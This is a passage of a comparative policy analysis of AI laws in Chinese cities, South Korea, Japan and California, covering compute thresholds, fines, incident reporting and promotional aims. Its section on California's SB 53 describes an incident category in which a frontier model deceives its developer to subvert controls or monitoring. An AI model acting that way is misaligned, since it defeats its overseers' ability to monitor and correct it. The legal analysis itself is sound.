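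The definition of a minor violation could matter more than the existence of a list. The Shanghai environment bureau's *上海市生态环境领域轻微违法行为依法不予行政处罚清单* (2025) lets a builder who starts work without an approved environmental assessment escape punishment for a first offence that did little harm, provided the builder stops promptly when ordered and restores the site. A similar AI list could excuse a company that skipped its risk assessment and then withdrew the product. That seems reasonable for a customer-service chatbot, but a developer cannot withdraw model weights that other people have already downloaded.

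### What a Chinese city may legislate

These gaps would deserve less criticism if the cities had no power to write stronger rules. China's Legislation Law reserves some subjects for the national legislature, including crime, personal liberty and the basic rules of civil law. On most other subjects, Shanghai, which has the rank of a province, may legislate before the national government does, but any provision that conflicts with a later national law becomes invalid. Ordinary large cities such as Suzhou may legislate on fewer subjects, mainly urban management, the environment, cultural heritage and local governance.

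Shenzhen is a special economic zone, one of the areas that the central government set up to try out market reforms. This status gives its legislature the additional power to adapt national rules inside the zone, as long as it follows their basic principles. The first article of Shenzhen's AI regulation reflects this power in Chinese by basing the regulation on the "basic principles" of national laws and administrative regulations. The English translation omits the words "basic principles". Shanghai's first article bases its regulation on the laws and regulations themselves.

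Both cities could have included fines. The national law on administrative penalties allows local regulations to create most kinds of penalty, though not detention or the loss of a business licence. If a national law already punishes the same conduct, the city must stay within that law's limits. Shenzhen's regulation on connected vehicles, which the same legislature adopted in the summer of 2022, has a chapter on legal liability. The lack of fines for skipping an AI risk assessment therefore looks deliberate.

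It may have been sensible for the cities not to impose strict duties on frontier models. A developer can move its headquarters to another city that offers similar subsidies, and Shenzhen would find it difficult to apply a strict duty to a model trained in Hangzhou, even if millions of people in Shenzhen use it. These are good reasons to put frontier duties in national law, but they also mean the city regulations cannot do much about the most dangerous models.

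### The firmer national rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 (DigiChina, *Forum*, 2023). They are national rules for AI systems that produce text, images or other content. Under Article 17, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the cyberspace authorities if its public service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers most public chatbots.

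The measures also provide fallback penalties, which Shenzhen's risk-review duty lacks. Article 21 refers first to the national cybersecurity, data and personal information laws, as Shenzhen's regulation does in part. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators may issue a warning or order the company to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

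Companies have filed under this duty. An official quoted in Wang (2026), *Shanghai aims to 'unlock' big ideas of AI*, said Shanghai had more than 150 registered large models. The law firm Merits & Tree, in *人工智能月刊* (2026), lists seven AI services for phones that completed the filing in July 2026, including Apple's, Huawei's and Samsung's. Local cyberspace offices also help enforce the national rules. MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* reports that Shanghai's office published figures on its part in a national campaign.

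The 2023 measures are also partly promotional. Their purpose clause begins with the healthy development of generative AI, and Article 3 repeats the phrase "inclusive and prudent". The national planning and industry ministries, which promote AI, issued them jointly with the cyberspace administration and four other bodies. So a Chinese law can contain promotional language and still impose a duty with a named enforcer and a penalty. The important differences from the city texts seem to be that the duty has a written procedure and that the lead agency is the cyberspace administration, whose main job is controlling the internet.

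The national filing is still a poor tool against catastrophic risk. A company that trains a powerful model but uses it only internally does not have to file, because the measures cover services to the public in China. The national cybersecurity standards committee's 2024 testing guidance lists 31 risks, most of which concern banned content, discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights. A model could pass those tests and still give expert help with a biological weapon to anyone who gets around its refusals.

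The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds less than might be expected of a national law. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the new article as part of a shift towards sector-specific rules. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reports that the AI provisions support research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and call for better ethical standards, stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. These are mostly tasks for the state. Like the cities' regulations, the article combines promotion and safety without giving developers a deadline or a required action.

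The same amendment does strengthen enforcement against cyber offences, as CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight* notes. The maximum fine for the gravest breaches of network security is now 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. An AI company could face such a fine for failing to secure its network, but not simply for failing to assess whether its model is dangerous.

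More detailed national duties have been introduced for one kind of product at a time. According to Merits & Tree, since 15 July 2026 providers of human-like AI companions may not design them to replace real relationships or make users dependent. This is a real safety duty for a consumer product, but it has little to do with how a developer handles its most capable models.

### Subsidies for passing a national safety check

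Some local governments have started to pay companies for completing the national filing. In Shenzhen, the Longgang district government's *深圳市龙岗区工业和信息化产业发展专项资金关于支持人工智能高质量发展若干措施* offers 2 million yuan for each of the first ten advanced models to pass it. A later draft, *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施（修订稿）*, proposes up to 500,000 yuan for every model that passes, capped at 2 million yuan per company per year.

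The bonus is a working example of a subsidy with a safety condition. It gives a small company a reason to finish the paperwork early, and the district does not decide whether the model passes, which limits the conflict of interest. But a company that wants to offer a public chatbot has to file anyway, and the bonus pays nothing extra to a developer that tests its model more thoroughly than the filing requires.

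The earlier Longgang document also proposes exploring a scheme in which the district would give AI companies computing power in return for shares. This would create a sharper conflict than an ordinary grant. If the cyberspace authorities suspended a company's service, the district's shares could lose value, so local officials would have a financial reason to argue against the suspension.

### Local regulations since 2022

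Later local regulations have mostly extended promotion to new products. Hangzhou's legislature approved one on robots in December 2025. *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* (Hangzhou Municipal Government, 2025) describes its support for research, trials, data access and government purchasing. The news service Cailian Press reported in *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规在苏州出台* (2026) that Suzhou had issued Jiangsu province's first AI-specific local regulation.

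By July 2026, Jiangsu was considering a province-wide regulation. The draft covers "tokens", the small units of data that models process, and calls for the province to produce more of them and explore trading them. On safety, it provides for a rapid-response system across several departments, ethical governance and public safety-technology services, as Xinhua Daily reported in *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026). The head of the provincial industry department presented the draft to the legislature.

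Xiamen, another special economic zone, gave its draft a first reading in August. Cai (2026), in *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审 着力构建全链条制度保障体系*, describes graded supervision that is again "inclusive and prudent" and a plan to station AI specialists from the industry department in government offices and industrial parks. These specialists would help plan projects and give technical guidance. They could learn a lot about how organisations use AI, and that kind of knowledge might justify combining promotion and regulation. However, their tasks do not include looking for hazards.

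Hangzhou's draft on the wider AI industry, which went out for comment in July, goes a little further. Merits & Tree summarises it as including systems for assessing AI safety risks and responding to emergencies. An emergency system could help in a serious incident if developers had to report incidents to it.

None of these accounts describes a compute threshold, a frontier AI framework or a duty to report critical safety incidents. They discuss general-purpose models mainly as something to encourage. Shenzhen does not seem to have amended its AI regulation, though it does update other technology laws. The city government's *深圳市人民政府公报* (2026) contains amendments to the city's connected-vehicle regulation that took effect on 1 July 2026.

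### Industrial plans or trials for national law?

People commonly read the city regulations either as industrial plans with some safety language attached or as trials of rules that the national government may later adopt. If they are trials, some of their vagueness is excusable, since a first attempt at a rule does not have to be complete.

Shenzhen's official explanation of its regulation, which CSET also translated, supports both readings. It cites a 2020 plan in which the central government asked the city to take the lead in exploring fields such as AI, and it proposes using the zone's legislative power for "pilot trials". It also calls high-quality development of the industry the regulation's "core purpose" and sets a goal of making Shenzhen the world's leading base for AI. Outside commentary took up both ideas: China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China* suggested at the draft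 stage that Shenzhen's rules could influence national standards, and Wang's *Shanghai heads for AI high ground* (2022) described Shanghai's rules as "relaxed regulations" that encourage exploration.

The cities' later actions are more informative. To test a safety rule, a city has to put it into effect and record the results. The cities apparently never did this for the high-risk duties, but they did for the subsidies and computing plans. If the regulations were trials, they mostly tested ways of promoting AI.

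The timing also suggests that the national filing duty did not come from the cities. The cyberspace administration began requiring some companies to file their recommendation algorithms in March 2022, months before either city adopted its regulation. The 2023 measures extended that system to generative AI.

Graded supervision is a better candidate for a local idea that spread to national policy. Both cities promised stricter treatment for riskier uses. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) describes a draft method for classifying AI applications by security level, which the national standards committee published in July 2026. But regulators elsewhere were already sorting AI by risk, so the resemblance alone does not show that the idea came from Shenzhen or Shanghai.

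The evidence of copying between local governments is clearer. Xinhua Daily reported that Jiangsu's drafters had no national AI law to follow and drew on Shanghai and Shenzhen to define the AI industry. Jiangsu's industry chief also justified the draft in nearly the same words as Shenzhen's 2022 explanation, including the need to consider an emerging global system of AI governance and to involve many parties. This copying may spread the gaps in the Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations along with any good rules.

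Local governments also like to be first. Shenzhen passed China's first AI industry law, Shanghai the first at provincial level, Hangzhou the first on embodied robots and Suzhou the first in Jiangsu. Officials get credit for passing the first law, but no comparable credit for finishing its procedures for high-risk AI four years later.

The industrial-plan reading fits the evidence on the regulations' safety provisions better than the trial reading does. The trial reading could still gain support if a national AI law borrowed from the cities' regulations. The State Council announced plans for such a law in 2023, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to speed up AI legislation. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the national legislature's session that ended on 6 November 2026 approved a treaty to establish a World AI Cooperation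 Organization and passed several laws, none of them an AI law. If the eventual law includes a list of high-risk products and a compulsory review, the drafting history may show whether Shanghai's Article 65 had any influence.

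## The texts of national laws in South Korea, Japan and elsewhere

South Korea already has a national AI law of the kind that China has only announced. The Framework Act, commonly called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It lets a ministry investigate and fine companies, and includes a safety duty specifically for frontier models. The Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations have no equivalent of either provision.

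### The promotional chapters and the ministry's two jobs

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korean lawmakers like to say 80 to 90% of the act promotes the industry. But of the act's 46 current articles, 19 (41%) deal with promotion if we follow Park's grouping and add three recent articles, and six (13%) put duties on companies. The lawmakers' figure is correct only if everything except the company duties counts as promotion, including the definitions and the fines.

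The promotional articles cover research, training data, start-ups, AI clusters, test facilities and data centres. An amendment in January 2026 extended them. The Ministry of Science and ICT now lists three articles that were not on its original list, one on helping people pay for AI products and two on research institutes. The amendment added no article to the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness.

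State bodies must also give AI products priority consideration when they buy goods and services. This rule took effect on 21 July, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Under the draft decree described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a product qualifies if the ministry adds it to a list, or if the industry's own association confirms that it uses AI, without having to confirm that it is safe.

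Article 35 of the Korean law links public purchasing to safety. State bodies must give priority to high-impact AI products whose providers have assessed the effects on fundamental rights. But a frontier developer that sells little to the Korean state loses almost nothing by skipping the assessment.

The science ministry runs most of the system. It writes a national AI plan every three years and supports the industry. It also receives safety results from frontier developers, decides on request whether a system is high-impact, investigates breaches and orders companies to correct them. The AI Safety Institute, which Article 12 places under the ministry, studies risks, develops evaluation standards and works with foreign counterparts. Its staff can advise the ministry on technical matters, but the minister holds the power to issue orders.

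A presidential committee approves the national plan and can press ministries to change their rules. It shares the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, so it is a weak check on promotion of the industry. The committee and the ministry jointly issued the current plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Its twelve strategic fields include computing infrastructure, talent, AI models and "regulatory innovation". None has safety in its title, although the field called "AI basic society" could cover some of it.

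Park's history of the ministry complicates the picture of a promoter that would rather not regulate. AI policy went to the part of the ministry that descends from the old telecommunications regulator, which had already extended its authority from post and telecoms to internet platforms. Park argues that the ministry chose a law covering every sector partly to win authority over AI before other agencies did. A ministry that wants authority has a reason to write a broad law, and one that wants the industry to grow has a reason to keep breaches cheap. The Korean act is broad and its fines are low, so it fits both motives. (Park is also a participant, having advised the ministry against copying the EU in 2021 and later worked with the presidential committee.)

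### Why the act contains safety duties at all

In South Korea, safety duties seem to have been used to win votes for promoting the AI industry, although a joint bill is supposed to work the other way around. Park reports that ministry officials informally described a legal basis for promotion as the main aim, and the regulatory parts as a concession they had to make to get support from activist groups and progressive lawmakers.

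The removal of one clause from South Korea's AI act supports this account. The ministry wanted the act to state a principle of "allow first, regulate later". Activist groups objected, and in 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the clause. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024. The next parliament removed the clause and passed the act in December 2024.

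The supporters of safety rules had enough bargaining power to remove a promotional principle that officials could have cited against almost any new restriction, but they did not get the bans they also wanted on certain AI practices. A ministry that needs their votes for a promotional law has good reason to offer duties that sound serious but cost companies little, so the penalties are a better guide to the bargain than the list of duties.

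### Article 32 and the largest models

Article 32, the act's frontier provision, applies to AI systems trained with more computation than a limit the government sets by decree. Lawyers usually call these systems "high-performance" or "large-scale" AI. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. They must also run a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, and submit the results to the minister.

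The article sets no deadline for submitting the results and leaves the details to a ministerial notice. It does not require the company to publish anything or to report individual accidents when they happen. Unless the notice requires more, a company could comply with the article even if the ministry learned about a serious accident only from a later submission.

Under the decree, the duty applies only to systems that meet three conditions. The first is a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as California's. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the system must also apply cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. Park's version of the last condition includes impacts on life and physical safety.

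A developer can check the amount of computation against its own training records. The other two conditions are much easier to dispute. The meaning of "cutting-edge" presumably changes as the field advances, so the duty could stop applying to a widely used model when a better one appears, even though the older model is no safer. A developer could also argue that its safeguards make a widespread impact unlikely, although much of the purpose of the assessment is to test those safeguards. The legislature mentioned only computation in Article 32, so the government narrowed the duty by adding the other two conditions. A court might have to decide whether the government had the power to do that.

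The AI Safety Institute took responsibility for the guideline that explains how to comply. Park considers its requirements rigorous, but also broad and ambiguous. Park would also reconsider the threshold, because it counts only training computation, while a model's abilities now depend heavily on the computation it uses while answering.

### Which models meet the conditions

According to Park, no Korean model had reached 10^26 operations by March 2026, and only a few American models probably had. Park cites Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These are outsiders' estimates, and Park calls such forecasts speculative. But both models would fall below 10^26 only if Epoch had overestimated the figure for Grok 4 by a factor of five and the figure for GPT-4.5 by a factor of nearly four.

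Both models could reasonably be called cutting-edge when they came out in 2025. Large general-purpose models also seem likely to meet the impact condition, since people use them for medical, legal and technical questions. Article 32 therefore probably covered at least two developers when it took effect, and newer models have probably added to that number.

If only American companies are covered, the ministry's two jobs conflict less than they seem to. A strict order against a foreign developer would not hurt the Korean companies that the ministry is trying to build up, and might even help them. The ministry could still be lenient for other reasons. Park reports that the government has weighed the views of large US technology companies carefully because of the alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and its need for the companies' technology. The conflict of interest would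 grow once a Korean developer trained a model above the threshold, which is one goal of the national plan.

It is less clear whether the act covers models that a developer uses only internally. The act defines an AI developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI, which includes a company that already sells one AI service but not a company that provides nothing. Article 32, which sets out the safety duty, refers to a developer's AI systems in general, whereas the articles on high-impact AI apply "when providing" a product or service. Read literally, Article 32 could therefore also cover the unreleased models of a company that already sells AI. But the act applies to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and a developer could argue that a model running only in an American laboratory affects neither.

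### High-impact AI

Articles 33 to 35 deal with how people use AI. The act lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans, transport and school assessment. A system in one of these areas is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. A company must check whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm.

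If the system qualifies, Article 34 requires a risk-management plan, a plan for explaining the system's results, measures to protect users, human oversight and records of these measures. Companies must keep the records for five years and post the main points at their premises or on their websites. Article 35 says only that a company "shall endeavor" to carry out an impact assessment, and Park confirms that failing to do so brings no order or fine.

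The ministry's guidelines greatly narrowed these duties. They mostly exclude systems in which a human makes the final decision, and the decree exempts products such as digital medical devices and self-driving cars from some or all of Article 34 if they comply with their own sector's laws. According to Park, the ministry acknowledged that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify, and said the rules were aimed at future risks.

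The guidelines also changed whom the law protects. Suppose one company develops software for screening job applicants and another uses it to hire staff. Under the EU's AI Act, both companies have duties, and the applicants are among the people the law protects. Under the Korean ministry's reading, the hiring company is a "user", so the developer has to protect it, and most of the duties do not protect the applicants. Park compares this to an environmental law that protected only the buyers of a polluting product. The guidelines do recommend considering affected people. They do not bind the courts, which could read the act differently.

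Companies still find the division of duties confusing. A lawyer quoted by 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, said in November that it was unclear who bears which duty. The lawyer added that the act lacks adequate provisions for settling liability and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident. Unclear duties may deter careful companies while remaining hard to enforce against those that are careless.

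### What a breach costs

Companies do not face the 30 million won fine (about $21,000) directly for most breaches of the safety duties. Combining Shin & Kim's summary with the list of fines from the law firm Cooley gives the following order:

- The ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI. It can also fine a large foreign company directly for not appointing a representative in South Korea.
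- For missing labels on AI-generated content, and for breaches of the high-impact duties in Article 34, the ministry must first order a correction. It can fine the company only if the company disobeys.
- Article 32 is not among the directly fined breaches either. A frontier developer that never assessed its model's risks would first receive an order, and would face the fine for ignoring it.

It is therefore easier to punish a company for hiding its use of AI from a customer than for skipping a frontier risk assessment. There is a reasonable case for giving companies a chance to correct paperwork, but the same procedure works badly for a dangerous model already in use, because the ministry has to discover the breach, investigate it and issue an order before any penalty is possible.

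The fine is tiny for the companies that matter most. A foreign company must appoint a representative if its annual revenue reaches 1 trillion won, among other triggers. The maximum fine is 0.003% of that, or about 16 minutes of revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, which the largest now exceed, it is a little over one minute of revenue. Assigning one engineer to the risk assessment for a few months would cost more than the fine for refusing to do it.

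Lee compares the maximum Korean fine with the EU's €35 million, which is about 2,000 times as high. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the €35 million applies to banned uses of AI and the Korean act bans none. For general-purpose models, the EU's maximum is €15 million, which is nearly 900 times the Korean fine, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

The ministry's power to order a suspension is potentially much stronger. Cooley says the ministry can use it when a service threatens safety, and a developer that lost its Korean customers for a month could lose far more than 30 million won. But under the act, a company that defies the order faces only the same small fine. The power therefore works mainly on companies that would obey anyway, perhaps because they have Korean customers, offices or government contracts to protect. Most large developers are probably in that position,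 so the power is useful, but it depends on their wish to stay on good terms with the government.

### Too weak or too broad?

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min, 2025) is the best-known criticism from those who favor stricter regulation. Min, a privacy lawyer writing about the September 2025 draft of the decree, argues that the government prioritized promoting AI so heavily that the law's regulatory functions became largely symbolic. Min's evidence includes the low fine, the planned grace period, the high computation threshold and the ministry's decision not to add any new areas to the high-impact list. Min expects most of the actual regulation of AI to come from South Korea's privacy law.

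The point about the fine is hard to answer. Min's complaint about the threshold for appointing a local representative is weaker, at least for catastrophic risk, because the developers of the largest models are the foreign companies most likely to exceed it. Privacy law is also a poor substitute here, since a model could help someone plan a cyberattack without misusing personal data. (Min and Lee both give the computation threshold in operations *per second*, which would measure the speed of a computer. The decree counts all the operations used in training.)

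ITIF makes the opposite criticism, that the regulatory part of the act is too broad and blunt, though it likes the national strategy and much of the industrial policy. Besides its complaint about paperwork, it argues that the definition of an AI system could cover ordinary statistical software and even some spreadsheet models, and that labels are technically fragile. Lee reports a survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply.

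The worry about spreadsheets seems overstated. Although the definition is broad, the duties apply only to generative, high-impact or very large systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers of most AI systems have no obligations under the act. ITIF's objection to the paperwork is stronger. It wants the AI Safety Institute to test deployed models in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish the findings. Even though ITIF would remove the computation threshold, this could give outsiders more information about frontier models than Article 32 does, because only the ministry sees what companies file under that article.

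The two criticisms are mostly compatible, since ITIF's is about the cost of complying and Min's is about the penalty for breaking the law. A start-up that tries to comply may have to hire a consultant and write several plans, while a rich developer can ignore an order and pay a $21,000 fine. Raising the maximum fine for large companies and requiring fewer documents from small ones would address much of both criticisms.

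The ministry has mainly responded to the charge of overregulation. In January 2026 it again stressed minimum regulation and described the act as focused on industry promotion. It gave critics who wanted more time a smaller concession than they asked for. A member of parliament proposed delaying the regulatory provisions for three years, but the bill failed to win support in committee, and the ministry denied that it had decided on a delay. This counts a little against Min's reading, because a government that wanted purely symbolic rules could have accepted the delay and blamed parliament for it.

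### Proposals to change the Korean act

The government's advisers share many of the objections. In its action plan, the presidential committee found that the act's regulatory provisions "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency", in Park's translation. The committee told the ministry to protect affected people rather than "users", and to divide the duties more clearly between those who develop, distribute and use AI. This part of the plan drew on an earlier proposal that Park helped to draft, so the plan and Park's article are not independent judgements.

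Members of South Korea's parliament introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Others would loosen the rules, for instance by exempting simple photo editing from the labelling duty.

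The designation bill could fix a weakness in Article 32 by letting officials cover a dangerous model that used less computation than the threshold. It would also give them more discretion, which makes regulatory capture easier, so it would matter who made the designation and whether they had to explain a refusal to designate a model. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reported that the presidential committee decided in November that the government should generally amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. New duties for frontier AI would therefore probably go into the same promotional statute.

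### Japan, Vietnam and Peru

Japan's 2025 law, which has the word "promotion" in its title, contains hardly any regulation. Park describes it as a "soft law" approach that relies on government guidance, cooperation and international norms. Under Article 7, companies that use AI in their business are to try to use it actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with the AI measures of national and local government. Under Article 16, the state must study cases in which AI harmed people's rights and respond with guidance and advice, but the law imposes no fines.

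The content of the cooperation duty depends on what the government asks for. If officials asked a developer for its safety tests, the developer would be legally required to cooperate but would face no penalty for refusing. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, this is a norm. It may still have some effect, since Japanese companies have long followed informal official guidance. It is much less certain that an American frontier developer would hand over embarrassing test results in response to such a request.

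Japan and South Korea both want their AI industries to grow, but their laws are very different, so a promotional aim does not determine how much a law requires of companies. The difference may partly depend on who had to agree to each bill, given what activist groups obtained in South Korea.

Vietnam first put its AI provisions in a law on the digital technology industry, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A separate AI law replaced them on 1 March, after two months at most. Peru kept a promotional title for its 2023 law, which "promotes the use" of AI for economic and social development, but Park counts it, like Vietnam's, among the laws that apply one set of rules across many sectors. Peru's government took about two years to issue the detailed regulations, which came into force on the same day as the Korean act. That was slow, but Shenzhen and Shanghai have taken even longer with their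 rules for high-risk AI.

The table applies the six-question test to the main Korean duties and to Japan's cooperation duty. Article 32 passes only narrowly, because two of its three conditions are vague. The test accepts any definite penalty for a breach, however small, and the penalty here is close to nothing for a frontier developer.

| Duty | Whom does it bind? | What triggers it? | What must they do? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? | Does the enforcer also promote AI? |
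|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Art. 31(1): notice | AI providers | Offering generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance | Science ministry | Fine of up to 30 million won | Yes |
| South Korea, Art. 31(2)–(3): labels | Providers of generative AI and realistic synthetic media | Providing AI-generated content | Label it | Science ministry | Corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won | Yes |
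| South Korea, Art. 32: frontier safety | Companies responsible for the largest systems | 10^26 operations, cutting-edge technology and a likely widespread impact | Assess and reduce risks, monitor accidents and submit results | Science ministry | Corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won | Yes |
| South Korea, Art. 34: high-impact AI | Providers of high-impact AI | Use in a listed area with a significant possible effect | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide oversight and keep records | Science ministry | Corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won | Yes |
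| South Korea, Art. 35: impact assessment | Providers of high-impact AI | Offering a high-impact product or service | Try to assess effects on fundamental rights | Nobody, except state buyers who give priority to assessed products | No penalty | Yes |
| Japan, Art. 7: cooperation | Companies that use AI in their business | A government AI measure | Cooperate | National and local government | No penalty | Yes |

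## US state frontier laws and what was dropped on the way

California's SB 53 uses the same threshold as South Korea's decree, 10^26 training operations, but its balance between promotion and regulation is almost the reverse of the Korean act's. Most of SB 53 regulates frontier developers, and its only promotional section covers CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined CalCompute with much stricter duties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws with no promotional part. We can therefore compare what happened to safety duties when the promotion stayed the same, as in the two California texts, and when there was none, as in New York and Illinois.

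### What SB 53 requires developers to publish

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the full text of the statute, sets out two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

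SB 53 centrally requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. SB 53 is clearer about internal models than South Korea's Article 32, which leaves their status uncertain.

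But the developer only has to describe its approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these documents. A company could set its danger threshold very high and still comply, as long as it disclosed that threshold.

SB 53's duty to comply lets the state enforce the promises in a company's own framework, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a developer commits to running a specific biological-weapons test on every model, it breaks the law by skipping the test once, while a violation of a commitment to "appropriate testing" is much harder to prove. A company can also lower its standards by rewriting its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

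Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. For smaller developers, this is little more than a product description, with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card, which many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

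Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

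SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

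Of the four events, only the deception event can occur before anyone has suffered harm, so it is the most useful early warning. It is probably also the easiest to dispute, because the developer is the first to judge whether the behaviour increased the risk enough to count.

The whistleblower chapter has a separate, broader definition that also counts theft of model weights that leads to damage to or loss of property. This definition affects which employees the law protects but does not widen the duty to report, so quoting it to describe the reporting duty will overstate that duty.

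A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. Brookings estimated that the law covers five to eight companies, so the office may struggle to say anything informative without revealing which company it means.

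The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

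An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. This heavy burden may make the whistleblower protections more valuable than the incident reports, because the state otherwise depends on what companies choose to file. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct and might not cover a report about a dangerous but legal decision.

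### The penalties

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer risks the penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework.

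For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is about 53 minutes of revenue, compared with about one minute for the Korean fine. If a court counted each missing document as a separate violation, a company that skipped its framework, four quarterly summaries and the reports on five new models could owe up to $10 million. That is still a small sum for such a company, so publicity and the risk of other lawsuits probably deter it more than the penalty does.

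Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty section does not apply to them. A well-funded start-up could train a model above the frontier threshold before it had much revenue, and would then have less reason to comply than an older company with a similar model.

SB 53's penalty section doesn't give the state power to stop a release. The Attorney General may be able to seek a court order under another law, since SB 53 leaves other remedies intact, but South Korea's ministry can order a suspension itself.

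| SB 53 duty | Whom does it bind? | What triggers it? | What must they do? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? | Does the enforcer also promote AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large frontier developers | Training a model above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and comply with it | Attorney General, with help from whistleblowers and readers | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
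| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish basic facts, plus risk summaries if large | Attorney General | Up to $1 million if large, otherwise none stated | No |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Discovering one of four events | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Up to $1 million if large, otherwise none stated | No |
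| No retaliation | All frontier developers | A protected disclosure by a covered employee | Leave the employee unpunished | Courts, if the employee sues | Court orders, legal fees and other remedies | No |

For large developers, every row passes the test for a meaningful duty. The duties are weakest in their content, because a duty can pass the test whether or not the framework is any good.

### CalCompute has a plan but apparently no money

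The promotional section provides for a 14-member consortium inside the Government Operations Agency to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California. The Assembly committee explains that universities lack the computing power to do research at the scale of the large developers. The consortium must report by 1 January 2027 and then dissolves. Even with full funding, this section would produce only a plan, and the state would need more money to build the cluster.

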